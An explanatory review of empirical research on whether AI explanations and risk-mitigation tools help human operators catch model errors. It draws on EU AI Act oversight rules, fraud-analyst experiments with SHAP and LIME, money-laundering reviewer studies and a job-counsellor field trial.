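# Do explanations and safeguards help the people who use high-risk AI systems? The empirical evidence

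## What explanation and risk-mitigation tools are, and how their effect is measured

Explanation and risk-mitigation tools are features that developers and employers add to AI systems so that the people who work with those systems can notice and stop mistakes. Usually, a model trained on past cases produces a score or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a bank employee approves or refuses a loan, or a doctor prescribes a drug. The model is sometimes wrong, and whether anyone catches the mistake depends partly on what the screen shows and what the procedure requires. Whether the added features appear to help people catch mistakes depends a good deal on how researchers measure the effect.

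A high-risk AI system is one whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the EU law of that name, gives credit scoring, exam scoring, CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery as examples. The legal category is more precise than the ordinary idea. The Commission's *Essential Services* guidance counts a score that supports a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage as high-risk, but not a system that only monitors borrowers after the bank has lent the money.

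An operator is a person who works with an AI system's output and can accept, change or stop it. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, adds two conditions: the operator has proper training, and enough authority to override the system. (The AI Act itself uses "operator" for organisations. Its operators include deployers, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, a deployer being any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.)

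### Five explanations of one loan decision

In this field, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced a particular output. Explanations come in several forms, which are easier to compare when applied to the same case.

In an invented example, an applicant asks a bank for a €12,000 loan over four years. She earns €2,300 a month, pays €690 a month on existing debts, started her present job eight months ago and missed one card payment last year. The bank's model puts her chance of default at 24%, compared with an average of 10% for all applicants. It recommends refusal for anyone above 20%.

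A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the estimate. SHAP, a common method, takes the gap between her 24% and the average 10% and divides it among the inputs by a rule from game theory. The loan officer might see debt payments at plus 9 percentage points, short time in the job at plus 5, the missed payment at plus 4 and income at minus 4, which add up to the 14-point gap. In principle, the rule works by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes. In an example with only debt and job length, adding debt first raises the estimate from 10% to 17%, and job length then raises it to 24%. Adding job length first raises the estimate only to 13%, and debt then adds the other 11 points. Debt gets the average of 7 and 11, which is 9, and job length gets the average of 7 and 3, which is 5. The order matters because debt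 raises this model's estimate more when the applicant is new in a job. Averaging hides this interaction, so the officer sees a 9 and a 5 with no sign that the effect of each input depends on the other.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, so it applies to the loan case only if the model reads scanned documents. The loan officer would be reassured if the map highlighted the salary line on the applicant's payslip, but not if it highlighted the employer's logo. In either case, the officer still has to guess what about the highlighted area mattered.

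A counterfactual describes a change that would have flipped the recommendation. If the applicant had paid €450 a month on her debts instead of €690, the estimate would have been 19% and the model would have recommended approval. This describes how the model behaves and doesn't imply that paying off debt would make her a safer borrower. Usually many changes would have flipped the recommendation (a longer time in her job might have), so somebody has to choose which one to display.

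Similar examples are past cases that the model treats as close to the present one, such as four earlier applicants with comparable debts and short employment, three of whom defaulted. The officer has to judge whether those cases really resemble the current one. Finally, the system can give written reasons, such as a sentence about high commitments relative to income and a limited employment history. A language model can write such a sentence for almost any decision, and the result is easy to read but hard to check against what the scoring model computed.

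All five can help in the same way, by connecting the model's output with information that the officer has and the model lacks. Suppose the file contains a letter showing that €300 of the monthly €690 is a car loan that ends next month. The attribution highlights debt, the officer remembers the letter, and he approves the loan. With only "24%, refuse" on the screen, he might not have thought of it. But the same attribution can also lead an officer to overlook the letter. Debt, a new job and a missed payment are plausible reasons for refusal, and an officer who accepts them may stop reading before he reaches it. The explanation alone can't tell us which will happen more often.

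A risk-mitigation tool is a feature or procedure meant to stop an AI error or bias from causing harm, and it need not explain anything. At the bank, it could be a warning that the model has seen few applicants with under a year in their job, or the officer's right to override the recommendation by deciding against it. The bank could also require him to record his own view before he sees the score. Psychologists call this kind of procedure cognitive forcing because it makes people think for themselves. Other tools are less closely tied to individual decisions, such as a fairness toolkit that lets a developer or auditor compare the model's error rates for men and women. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, an approval prompt makes the agent stop and ask for permission before it takes a step such as sending the refusal letter.

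### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, legally requires several of these tools. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could lead to harm. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This qualifier seems to allow a high-risk system with no explanation feature, so long as deployers can interpret the output some other way.

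*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system with a button or similar means. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Researchers use the term for the habit of accepting automated advice and neglecting evidence against it. Providers can build the safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

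Neither article specifies how to measure effective oversight. *Human oversight of AI*, an essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" because the law relies on people to reduce risks when there is little evidence that they do. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch lists the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight as a flawed assumption, but later recommends making a system's decisions explainable as a technical measure for better oversight.

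If such a decision seriously affects the applicant, she has a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in it, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. An explanation that tells her what she could change or contest may be of little use to the officer, who wants to know whether the model has got this case wrong.

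As of December 2026, none of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one harmonised standard,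 on quality management.

The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for older systems. The rules apply to a system already on the market on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore remain exempt for as long as it uses that model.

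### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers evaluate explanations at three levels. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) takes these levels from an earlier scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A program checks some property of the explanation, often its faithfulness, meaning how well the inputs it lists match the ones that affected the output. For the loan model, a researcher could blank out the debt figure and see whether the estimate falls by about as much as the attribution implies. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, usually students or online crowd workers, a simplified task. A popular one is forward simulation, in which participants see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. Application-grounded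 evaluation tests the real users on the real task, such as loan officers deciding loan applications. Amarasinghe and colleagues also ask for data from the place where the system will run, a measure of success that matches the organisation's goals, and enough cases, with the right comparison groups, to isolate the explanation's effect. Studies that meet all of these requirements are expensive and rare.

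There are reasons to doubt that results from algorithmic tests and forward simulation carry over to real decisions. An attribution can be perfectly faithful to the model and still list factors that a loan officer can do nothing about. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) cites studies in which non-technical users found little to act on in explanations that had performed well on algorithmic tests. In forward simulation, an officer who has learned that the model refuses anyone with debts above 30% of income can predict its decisions very well without knowing when that rule is wrong.

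Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the second doubt in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed American crowd workers 24 photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a stated percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, came with one of two explanations, either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a stand-in for the real one, in which they saw the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In the second, with 102 people in the final analysis, participants had to answer the fat question themselves, and those with AI help could use it or ignore it.

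On the proxy task, people did equally well with the two explanations. They correctly predicted the AI's answer 64% of the time with either one, and about 40% of the time when the explanation contained a mistake. Those figures alone would give a designer no reason to choose one over the other. On the real task, the explanations differed when the AI gave wrong advice, which is when an operator is needed. In those cases, people who saw similar plates still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw ingredient lists. When the advice was right, the figures were 78% and 81%, a difference that could be due to chance.

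So success at predicting the model did not predict success at the real task, but this finding is narrow. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment. The experiments' results differed only in cases where the AI was wrong and in what people said they preferred. The study also tested only two explanations of one simulated AI, so it can't show how closely proxy and real performance track each other in general. Buçinca and colleagues class their second experiment as application-grounded because ordinary people are the intended users of a nutrition tool, but a crowd worker who earns five dollars for judging plates of food is in a different position from a loan officer. However, they ran both experiments a second time with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

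### Why a fair test needs three arms

A trial has to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice it comes with. That takes three groups, or arms: people who decide alone, people who see the AI's advice, and people who see the same advice with an explanation. The difference in results between the last two groups is the explanation's incremental effect.

In the food experiment, the 18 people without AI answered 46% of the questions correctly, the 19 given only advice answered 68% correctly, and the 65 given advice and explanations answered 74% correctly. Advice therefore raised accuracy by 22 points, and explanations added another 6. Without the advice-only group, Buçinca and colleagues could only have reported that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by 28 points, which would not have helped a buyer decide whether to pay for the explanations.

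There are two reasons to be cautious about the 6-point gap. First, the statistical test gives p = .02, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty, but it treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger. Second, people without AI did slightly worse than a coin toss. Almost any advice helps someone who performs at that level, and professionals rarely do.

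Studies with experts have also left out the middle arm, in which people see the model's output without an explanation. In 2018 Scott Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthetists to spot, in recorded operations, patients whose blood oxygen was about to fall too low. The doctors did better with a model that displayed SHAP explanations than unaided. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept this as evidence that the system as a whole could improve decisions, but point out that nobody saw the model's risk score without the explanations. The study therefore provides no evidence about the explanations themselves. In their own experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues used all three arms and added groups who saw random or irrelevant explanations, much as a drug trial includes a placebo.

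Researchers can also compare people's accuracy with that of the AI alone. Measuring the AI's accuracy requires no participants, only running it on the same cases. In the food experiment, the AI alone was 75% accurate. People given advice and explanations were 74% accurate, about the same as if they had copied the AI every time.

### What people say, what they do and what results

Drawing on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers, Mansi and colleagues distinguish an AI's output from the user's decision and the eventual outcome. If an AI recommends 30 mg of penicillin and the doctor prescribes 50 mg, the recommendation is the output, the prescription is the decision, and the patient's reduced pain is the outcome. An explanation can affect the outcome only through the decision, and it may affect neither. When asked what actions would follow from knowing which variables the model had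 used, one doctor could think only of trusting the application more.

Researchers measure trust and satisfaction with questionnaires. These are easy to run, but people can prefer an explanation that helps them less. On the real task in the food experiment, people trusted the AI more when it showed ingredient lists than when it showed similar plates (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 68% called the ingredient lists more helpful, yet they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. On the proxy task the preference was reversed, and 62% said they would choose the AI that showed similar plates. In a slightly earlier study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, as Buçinca and colleagues report it, people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

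How researchers collect opinions can change them. Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, a standard method for testing interfaces. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people on the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people study them, which users at work have no particular reason to do.

Researchers can record how often people agree with the AI, how often they override it, and how long they take. These measures are objective but ambiguous. More agreement is an improvement only if the AI was right in the extra cases. People may take longer because they are checking carefully or because they are confused.

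The tools are meant to improve the results of decisions, but these results are the hardest effect to measure. The usual measure is accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equal, so Amarasinghe and colleagues, working on payment fraud, weight each error by the money at stake. In many jobs, people also learn the correct answer late or never. If a loan officer refuses a loan, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Experiments avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes, with the limitation that no decision in the experiment harms anyone.

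### When accuracy rises and fewer errors get caught

Accuracy can be a misleading measure even when researchers know every correct answer. Suppose an AI chooses between two options and is right in 80 of 100 cases. One group of people sees only its advice, and another also sees explanations. The two groups behave as follows.

| Per 100 cases | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
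| Right answers that people follow (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Right answers that people reject | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong answers that people follow (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong answers that people catch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 79 |
| Decisions that agree with the AI | 86 | 93 |

With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the first group makes 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions and the second makes 76 + 3 = 79, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy. Underreliance, which is rejecting the AI when it is right, falls from 10% to 5% of the right answers. Overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, rises from 70% to 85% of the wrong answers, so people catch only 15% of the AI's errors instead of 30%. If the explanations were meant to help operators stop mistakes, they had the opposite effect, but a study that reported only accuracy would show only a small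 improvement.

Without explanations, people overrode the AI 14 times and were right to do so 6 times. With explanations, they overrode it 7 times and were right 3 times, which is the same rate of three in seven. The explanations made people more compliant but no better or worse at judging when to override the AI. Telling them to trust the AI more could have had the same effect.

Both groups also did worse than the AI alone, which scored 80. Each AI error that people catch adds one correct decision to the AI's total, and each right answer they reject removes one. The first group gained 6 and lost 8, and the second gained 3 and lost 4. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that people catch and *u* is the share of its right answers that they reject, the team beats the AI only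 if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *u*. This is difficult when the AI is right 80% of the time, because *c* has to be more than four times *u*.

The more accurate the AI, the harder this condition is to meet. In-Mind uses the example of a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%, to raise the question of how often such doctors could tell its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. For a doctor's oversight to be of net benefit, the share of wrong diagnoses the doctor catches must be more than nine times the share of correct ones the doctor rejects. A doctor who rejects 5% of the tool's correct diagnoses must therefore catch more than 45% of its wrong ones. Real diagnosis is harder still, because it has more than two options, and a doctor who sees that one diagnosis is wrong may not find the right one.

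This comparison counts all mistakes equally. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might if a rejection only leads to a second look at the file. Per 100 cases, the AI alone then causes 20 × 5 = 100 units of harm, people with explanations 17 × 5 + 4 = 89, and people with advice but no explanations 14 × 5 + 8 = 78. The ranking is reversed, with the AI alone last and people without explanations first. In this example, the ranking reverses once a missed error does more than one and a third times as much harm as a needless rejection.

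Counting caught errors separately also lets a study use fewer decisions. With the conventional 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a study needs roughly 26,000 independent decisions in each arm to distinguish 78% accuracy from 79%, far more than a handful of professionals can provide. Distinguishing a 30% catch rate from a 15% one takes about 120 AI errors in each arm, or around 600 cases per arm if the AI is wrong one time in five.

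## Fraud analysts reviewing card payments

Online retailers use models to score card payments for their risk of fraud, and pay analysts to review the doubtful ones. The work suits experiments on explanations, because retailers have records of which past orders were fraudulent and can estimate what each mistake costs. (The EU AI Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk credit-scoring category, though their mistakes still cost customers money.)

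Two experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, involved the same retailer, model and three professional analysts. The researchers credited explanations with improving accuracy in the first, but a partly overlapping team found no benefit from them in the second.

The retailer's model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It gives each order a score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves orders below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see orders that the model can't classify with confidence. Their screen shows the addresses, the items, the buyer's device location and the card's history.

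Both experiments tested three feature-attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. LIME changes a case's inputs slightly thousands of times and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the score. TreeInterpreter follows the case down each decision tree and credits each input with the change in the prediction at the branches that use it. With every method, the analysts saw the six most influential inputs, in red if they raised the fraud score and in green if they lowered it. The methods often listed different inputs for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed inputs, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 24%.

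### The first experiment: half the orders were fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, drew 1,300 past orders from the band that analysts review, choosing them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 orders from the order details alone, 200 with the model's score added, and 300 for each type of explanation, shown alongside the score. They had to approve or decline every order.

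The analysts were right 62% of the time with the payment details alone, 51% with the model's score, and 57% to 60% with the score and explanations. The average decision took 60 seconds with the details alone, 45 with the score, and between 43 and 50 with the score and explanations. Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts were more accurate with any of the three explanation methods than with the score alone, but less accurate than without the model.

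The evidence for that improvement is weak. The gain of 6 to 9 points was not statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect differences of 15 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second experiment, describe the 2021 gain as statistically significant, but it was not significant in the original paper's tests. The significant accuracy result in 2021 was the drop from 62% to 51% when the analysts saw the score (p = .08, against a lenient threshold of .10).

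The artificial fraud rate also affected the results. Half of the orders were fraudulent, but the analysts approved roughly three-quarters or more of all orders in every arm, as if fraud were uncommon. With the details alone, they caught 36% of the frauds and correctly approved 84% of the genuine orders, for an overall accuracy of about 60%. At the retailer's real fraud rate of 15%, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of about 77% (0.15 × 36% + 0.85 × 84%).

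The same calculation gives 72% for the score alone and 78% to 80% for the score with explanations. The explanation arms would therefore have moved from second place to first, even with the analysts treating each kind of order as before. They wrongly declined fewer genuine orders when they had explanations, which raises overall accuracy more when a larger share of orders is genuine. Real analysts might behave differently at a different fraud rate, but the calculation shows that order details alone gave the most accurate decisions partly because of the sample's mix of fraudulent and genuine orders.

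### The second experiment: seven arms and two placebos

In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the 15% fraud rate and used orders that the analysts hadn't seen before. They also let the analysts escalate orders, as they can at work, where a senior colleague may then investigate further or contact the customer. The experiment had seven arms of 500 orders each, for a total of 3,500 decisions. The first five arms repeated the 2021 design: order details alone, details with the score, and the score with each of the three types of explanation.

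The other two arms were placebos, used to test whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. In one, the explanation listed inputs picked at random from those available to the model. In the other, it listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, the last two digits of the buyer's IP address or whether the amount contained a 4. The researchers coloured each irrelevant fact red or green at random.

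### Putting a price on each mistake

To weight mistakes by the money at stake, Amarasinghe and colleagues used percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of the possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of declined genuine orders + α × value of approved frauds] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all genuine orders]

The terms have the following meanings and values:

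- λ is a customer's future worth, as a multiple of the present order. The researchers set it at 3, after finding that customers came back 2.3 times in a year on average.
- β is the chance of losing the sale when an analyst declines a genuine order. The customer may pay with another card instead. The data couldn't show how often this happens, so the researchers assumed 0.5.
- δ is the chance that the declined customer never returns, set at 0.1 because the retailer was confident of keeping its customers.
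- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the order's value. It covers the lost goods, the card companies' charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The paper prints it as −3, but the formula works only if it is a cost of 3. With a negative number, approving frauds would reduce the loss.

Suppose a day's genuine orders total $1,000. Including future purchases, they could bring in $1,000 × (1 + 3) = $4,000. An analyst declines one genuine order of $100, which costs $100 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) = $80, and approves one fraud of $100, which costs $300. The loss is $380 out of $4,000, or 9.5%. If the analyst had instead stopped the fraud but declined four genuine orders of $100, the loss would have been lower, at $320 or 8%, despite four mistakes instead of two.

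### What changed and what stayed the same

In the results below for the seven arms, an escalated order counts as correctly decided, on the assumption that the senior analyst gets it right.

| What the analysts saw | Cost of errors (PDR) | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Orders escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
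| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The cost of errors did not differ significantly between any of the arms. Several of the cost figures were guesses, so the researchers recalculated the results with other values, including costs for an approved fraud that ranged from one to six times the order's value. No combination produced a significant difference.

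The score improved accuracy by almost 6 points (p = .03), whereas in the 2021 experiment it had reduced accuracy by 11. The two experiments' results conflict more sharply on the score than on explanations, and the money-based measure can't be the cause, since both teams reported accuracy. The score's benefit was worth little to the retailer, however. With the score, analysts wrongly declined fewer genuine orders (12% instead of 19%) but caught almost the same share of frauds, and missed frauds are the more expensive mistakes.

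LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven arms and also the highest cost. With random inputs, the analysts caught the same share of frauds as with LIME and declined slightly more genuine orders, yet the cost was only 9.0%. The frauds they missed with LIME were therefore probably larger. Each arm had about 75 frauds, so a few large orders can make a difference of this size.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when 15% of orders are fraudulent. Someone who approved every order without looking would be right 85% of the time, more often than the professionals in any of the seven arms. If fraudulent and genuine orders were of similar size, that person would also cost the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue, more than the professionals did in any arm.

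### Where the time went

The analysts were 28 seconds faster with the score than without it. Adding SHAP explanations to the score slowed them by 16 seconds and adding TreeInterpreter explanations slowed them by 14, both statistically significant differences. LIME explanations slowed them by 6 seconds, which could have been chance. Because employers also judge analysts on speed, Amarasinghe and colleagues concluded that the explanations had made things worse.

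These averages include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated order, an estimate based on conversations with the analysts. In the first arm, where 5.9% of orders were escalated, the penalty accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds. In the second, it accounts for about 13 of the 51. Without the penalty, the average falls only from about 44 seconds to 38, so the score mostly saved the senior colleague's time.

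Leaving out the penalty also changes the results for explanations. The analysts themselves spent about 42 to 49 seconds per order with the genuine explanations, and 49 and 53 seconds with the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts were faster with random inputs than with SHAP because they had learned by then to ignore unhelpful explanations. But the 11-second gap between the two comes entirely from the analysts escalating fewer orders with random inputs, and they seem to have spent just as long on each screen.

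### More confidence, no better decisions

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They chose the top rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of orders with the details alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, though the increase for SHAP could be due to chance. They also rated the information they had more highly with LIME, giving it a 4 or 5 for 68% of orders, compared with 54% with the score but no explanation.

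The analysts were most confident in the arm where their mistakes cost the most. If they had acted on that confidence, they would have escalated fewer orders, but the escalation rate didn't change significantly.

The analysts could also tell good explanations from bad ones. With the placebos, their confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. They rated the available information lower than when they had only the order details, although those details were still on the screen. Yet their errors cost about as much as with the genuine explanations. A retailer that chose the version the analysts preferred would have slowed them down without measurably improving their decisions.

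The comparison with a drug trial is imperfect, because patients aren't supposed to know that they are taking a placebo. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which compares useful explanations with empty ones, uses the term only for statements that add nothing, such as a restatement of the instructions, and rejects random or false explanations as a general baseline. By that standard the irrelevant facts were not a true placebo, because their colours falsely indicated that the seconds on the clock had raised or lowered the score. Still, analysts did no measurably better with genuine explanations than with ones they recognised as poor, which suggests that the genuine ones contained little that they needed.

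### How far the results can be trusted

Only three analysts took part, which was everyone available for this work. The results for speed stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between the analysts, so it is unlikely that one unusual person produced the findings. But even with orders randomly assigned to the arms, the study can't show how other analysts would respond, particularly less experienced ones.

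The analysts also went through the arms in a fixed order, starting with details, then the score, then SHAP and the other explanations, and finally the placebos. Some of the speed gained with the score may therefore have come from practice. Practice can't explain why the analysts slowed down again when explanations appeared, though unfamiliarity with a new display could. They spent little time in each arm and got no feedback on their mistakes, although they receive it regularly at work.

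The most worrying result in the table is the fall in the share of frauds caught, from 49% with the score to about 39% with the genuine explanations. The fall could be due to chance, but an experiment would need about 380 frauds in each arm, five times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a real drop of that size. The researchers were right to report no evidence of benefit, but they could not rule out that explanations led analysts to miss more fraud. Fatigue or habit could also explain the fall, because the share was just as low with random inputs and lower still with irrelevant facts, and those arms came last.

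It's also unclear which design change mattered most, because the researchers changed the fraud rate, the analysts' options, the sample size and the questionnaire together between the two experiments. The analysts had also taken part in a similar study before.

Finally, the experiments covered only general-purpose feature attributions. These may be especially unhelpful for the orders that analysts review, where the model's scores are inconclusive. An explanation of a score of 560 lists some reasons for suspicion and some against, most of which an experienced analyst has probably already noticed. Counterfactuals or similar past cases might work better, but neither team tested them.

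### What the analysts asked for

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth checking, but only if they kept making sense in the light of experience. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read each one carefully and checked it against the order. This checking may have lengthened decision times, and Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that analysts would always do it in their normal work.

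The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify. They also wanted to know whether the highlighted inputs matched how they and their team usually decided, and how accurate similar explanations had been in the past. One suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. These requests concern the analysts' own work more than the model's inner workings, and a better screen layout might help even without an explanation.

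They also pointed out that their goals change. Managers may want faster reviews around Black Friday, for example, or assign someone to high-value orders. A single cost formula can't capture these changes, although it comes closer than accuracy does.

### Newer studies of money-laundering reviewers

Amarasinghe and colleagues republished their results, with the same figures, at a major AI conference in 2024. More recent studies of bank staff who look for money laundering report results more favourable to AI tools, but none measures how much an explanation improves decisions.

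In *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's dissertation, Bagashvili (2025) had 52 employees of a Georgian bank do two tasks with a language-model chatbot and two without. The tasks included reviewing a contract in Slovak and checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account. With the chatbot, average time fell from 28 minutes to 14, and accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. The experiment tested AI assistance as a whole, particularly with foreign-language documents, and had no arm that could isolate the effect of explanations.

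In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared two kinds of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency activity. They found lists of inputs tiring to piece together and preferred explanations that traced a path through connected transactions. The comparison relies on ratings of qualities such as trust, clarity and usefulness, which had proved unreliable with the fraud analysts. Some reported p-values are also too small for their test statistics.

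The Singapore bank OCBC has tried explanations in live work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Analysts first saw SHAP charts beside the model's score but found the charts slow to interpret. The bank then had a language model turn the ten largest SHAP values into a short written account of patterns such as a sudden rise in incoming money. The analysts said this made it easier to judge whether an alert was plausible. In a test on 20 confirmed cases, however, the language models sometimes overstated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.

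During one month of using the new system, three analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rule-based system. Alerts also rose from 211 a month to 302. The bank replaced the detection rules and added the written explanations at the same time, so the improvement may have come entirely from better detection. The confirmation rate also depends on the analysts' own verdicts, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation could raise it by leading them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule.

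## Job counsellors shown the reasons for a risk score

A field experiment at a European public employment service could separate the effect of explanations from that of the model, which OCBC's trial could not. Two groups of counsellors used the same model on real job seekers, but only one group saw reasons for the model's scores. That group made less accurate decisions in the cases the model rated high-risk.

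*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020. The paper doesn't name the country, but *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) places the trial at Portugal's national employment agency. Counsellors there must rate each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment (being involuntarily out of work for a year or more) as low, medium or high. They then choose support such as retraining or help with a CV.

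The model used 95 inputs, 89 about the person and six about the job centre. The researchers built it with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They randomly assigned whole job centres because technical limits prevented them from assigning individual counsellors. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw the model's rating and the probability behind it. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six inputs chosen by SHAP, the method that divides a score among a model's inputs. A high rating came with the six inputs that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each.

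Each counsellor then kept the rating or replaced it, and scored from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the final rating. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

### Inferring a disagreement from overrides

Wan and colleagues studied what happens when an explanation contradicts a counsellor's existing beliefs. They inferred these beliefs from decisions in the centres without explanations, rather than asking the counsellors. To do this, they used LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps the most predictive characteristics and drops the rest.

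The researchers first used this method to predict the model's ratings, which gave a simple pattern that a counsellor might notice after seeing many ratings. People were more likely to get a high rating if they were over 56, received a social integration subsidy, had left their last job by mutual agreement or had a college education. The researchers then used the same method to predict whether counsellors lowered, kept or raised the rating. College education was the strongest predictor of a change. Counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings and rarely raised them.

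Each analysis kept nine characteristics, and only age and college education appeared in both. Age made almost no difference to whether counsellors changed a rating. College education was therefore the one clear conflict, because the model linked it to a higher risk of long-term unemployment and the counsellors apparently linked it to a lower one.

In an invented example, a 57-year-old graduate registers after leaving her job by mutual agreement, and the model rates her high-risk. The screen lists her age, how she left her job, her degree and three other features. A counsellor who sees a degree as an advantage may focus on it, decide the model is wrong and lower the rating without giving much thought to the other five features.

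### Less accurate decisions on high-risk cases

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high risk. The researchers counted keeping that rating as a counsellor's prediction of long-term unemployment, and lowering it to medium or low as a prediction that the person would avoid long-term unemployment. They also worked out which features the counsellors without explanations would have seen if they had been given them, so they could compare similar cases with and without explanations.

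Counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without when college education was not among the six features, and about 13.9 points less accurate when it was. The table combines coefficients from the researchers' more detailed regressions to show how much difference explanations made, depending on what the counsellor did.

| Counsellor's decision | College education listed? | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in confidence (five-point scale) |
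|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept the high rating | Yes | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Lowered the rating | No | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Lowered the rating | Yes | −19.2 | −0.06 |

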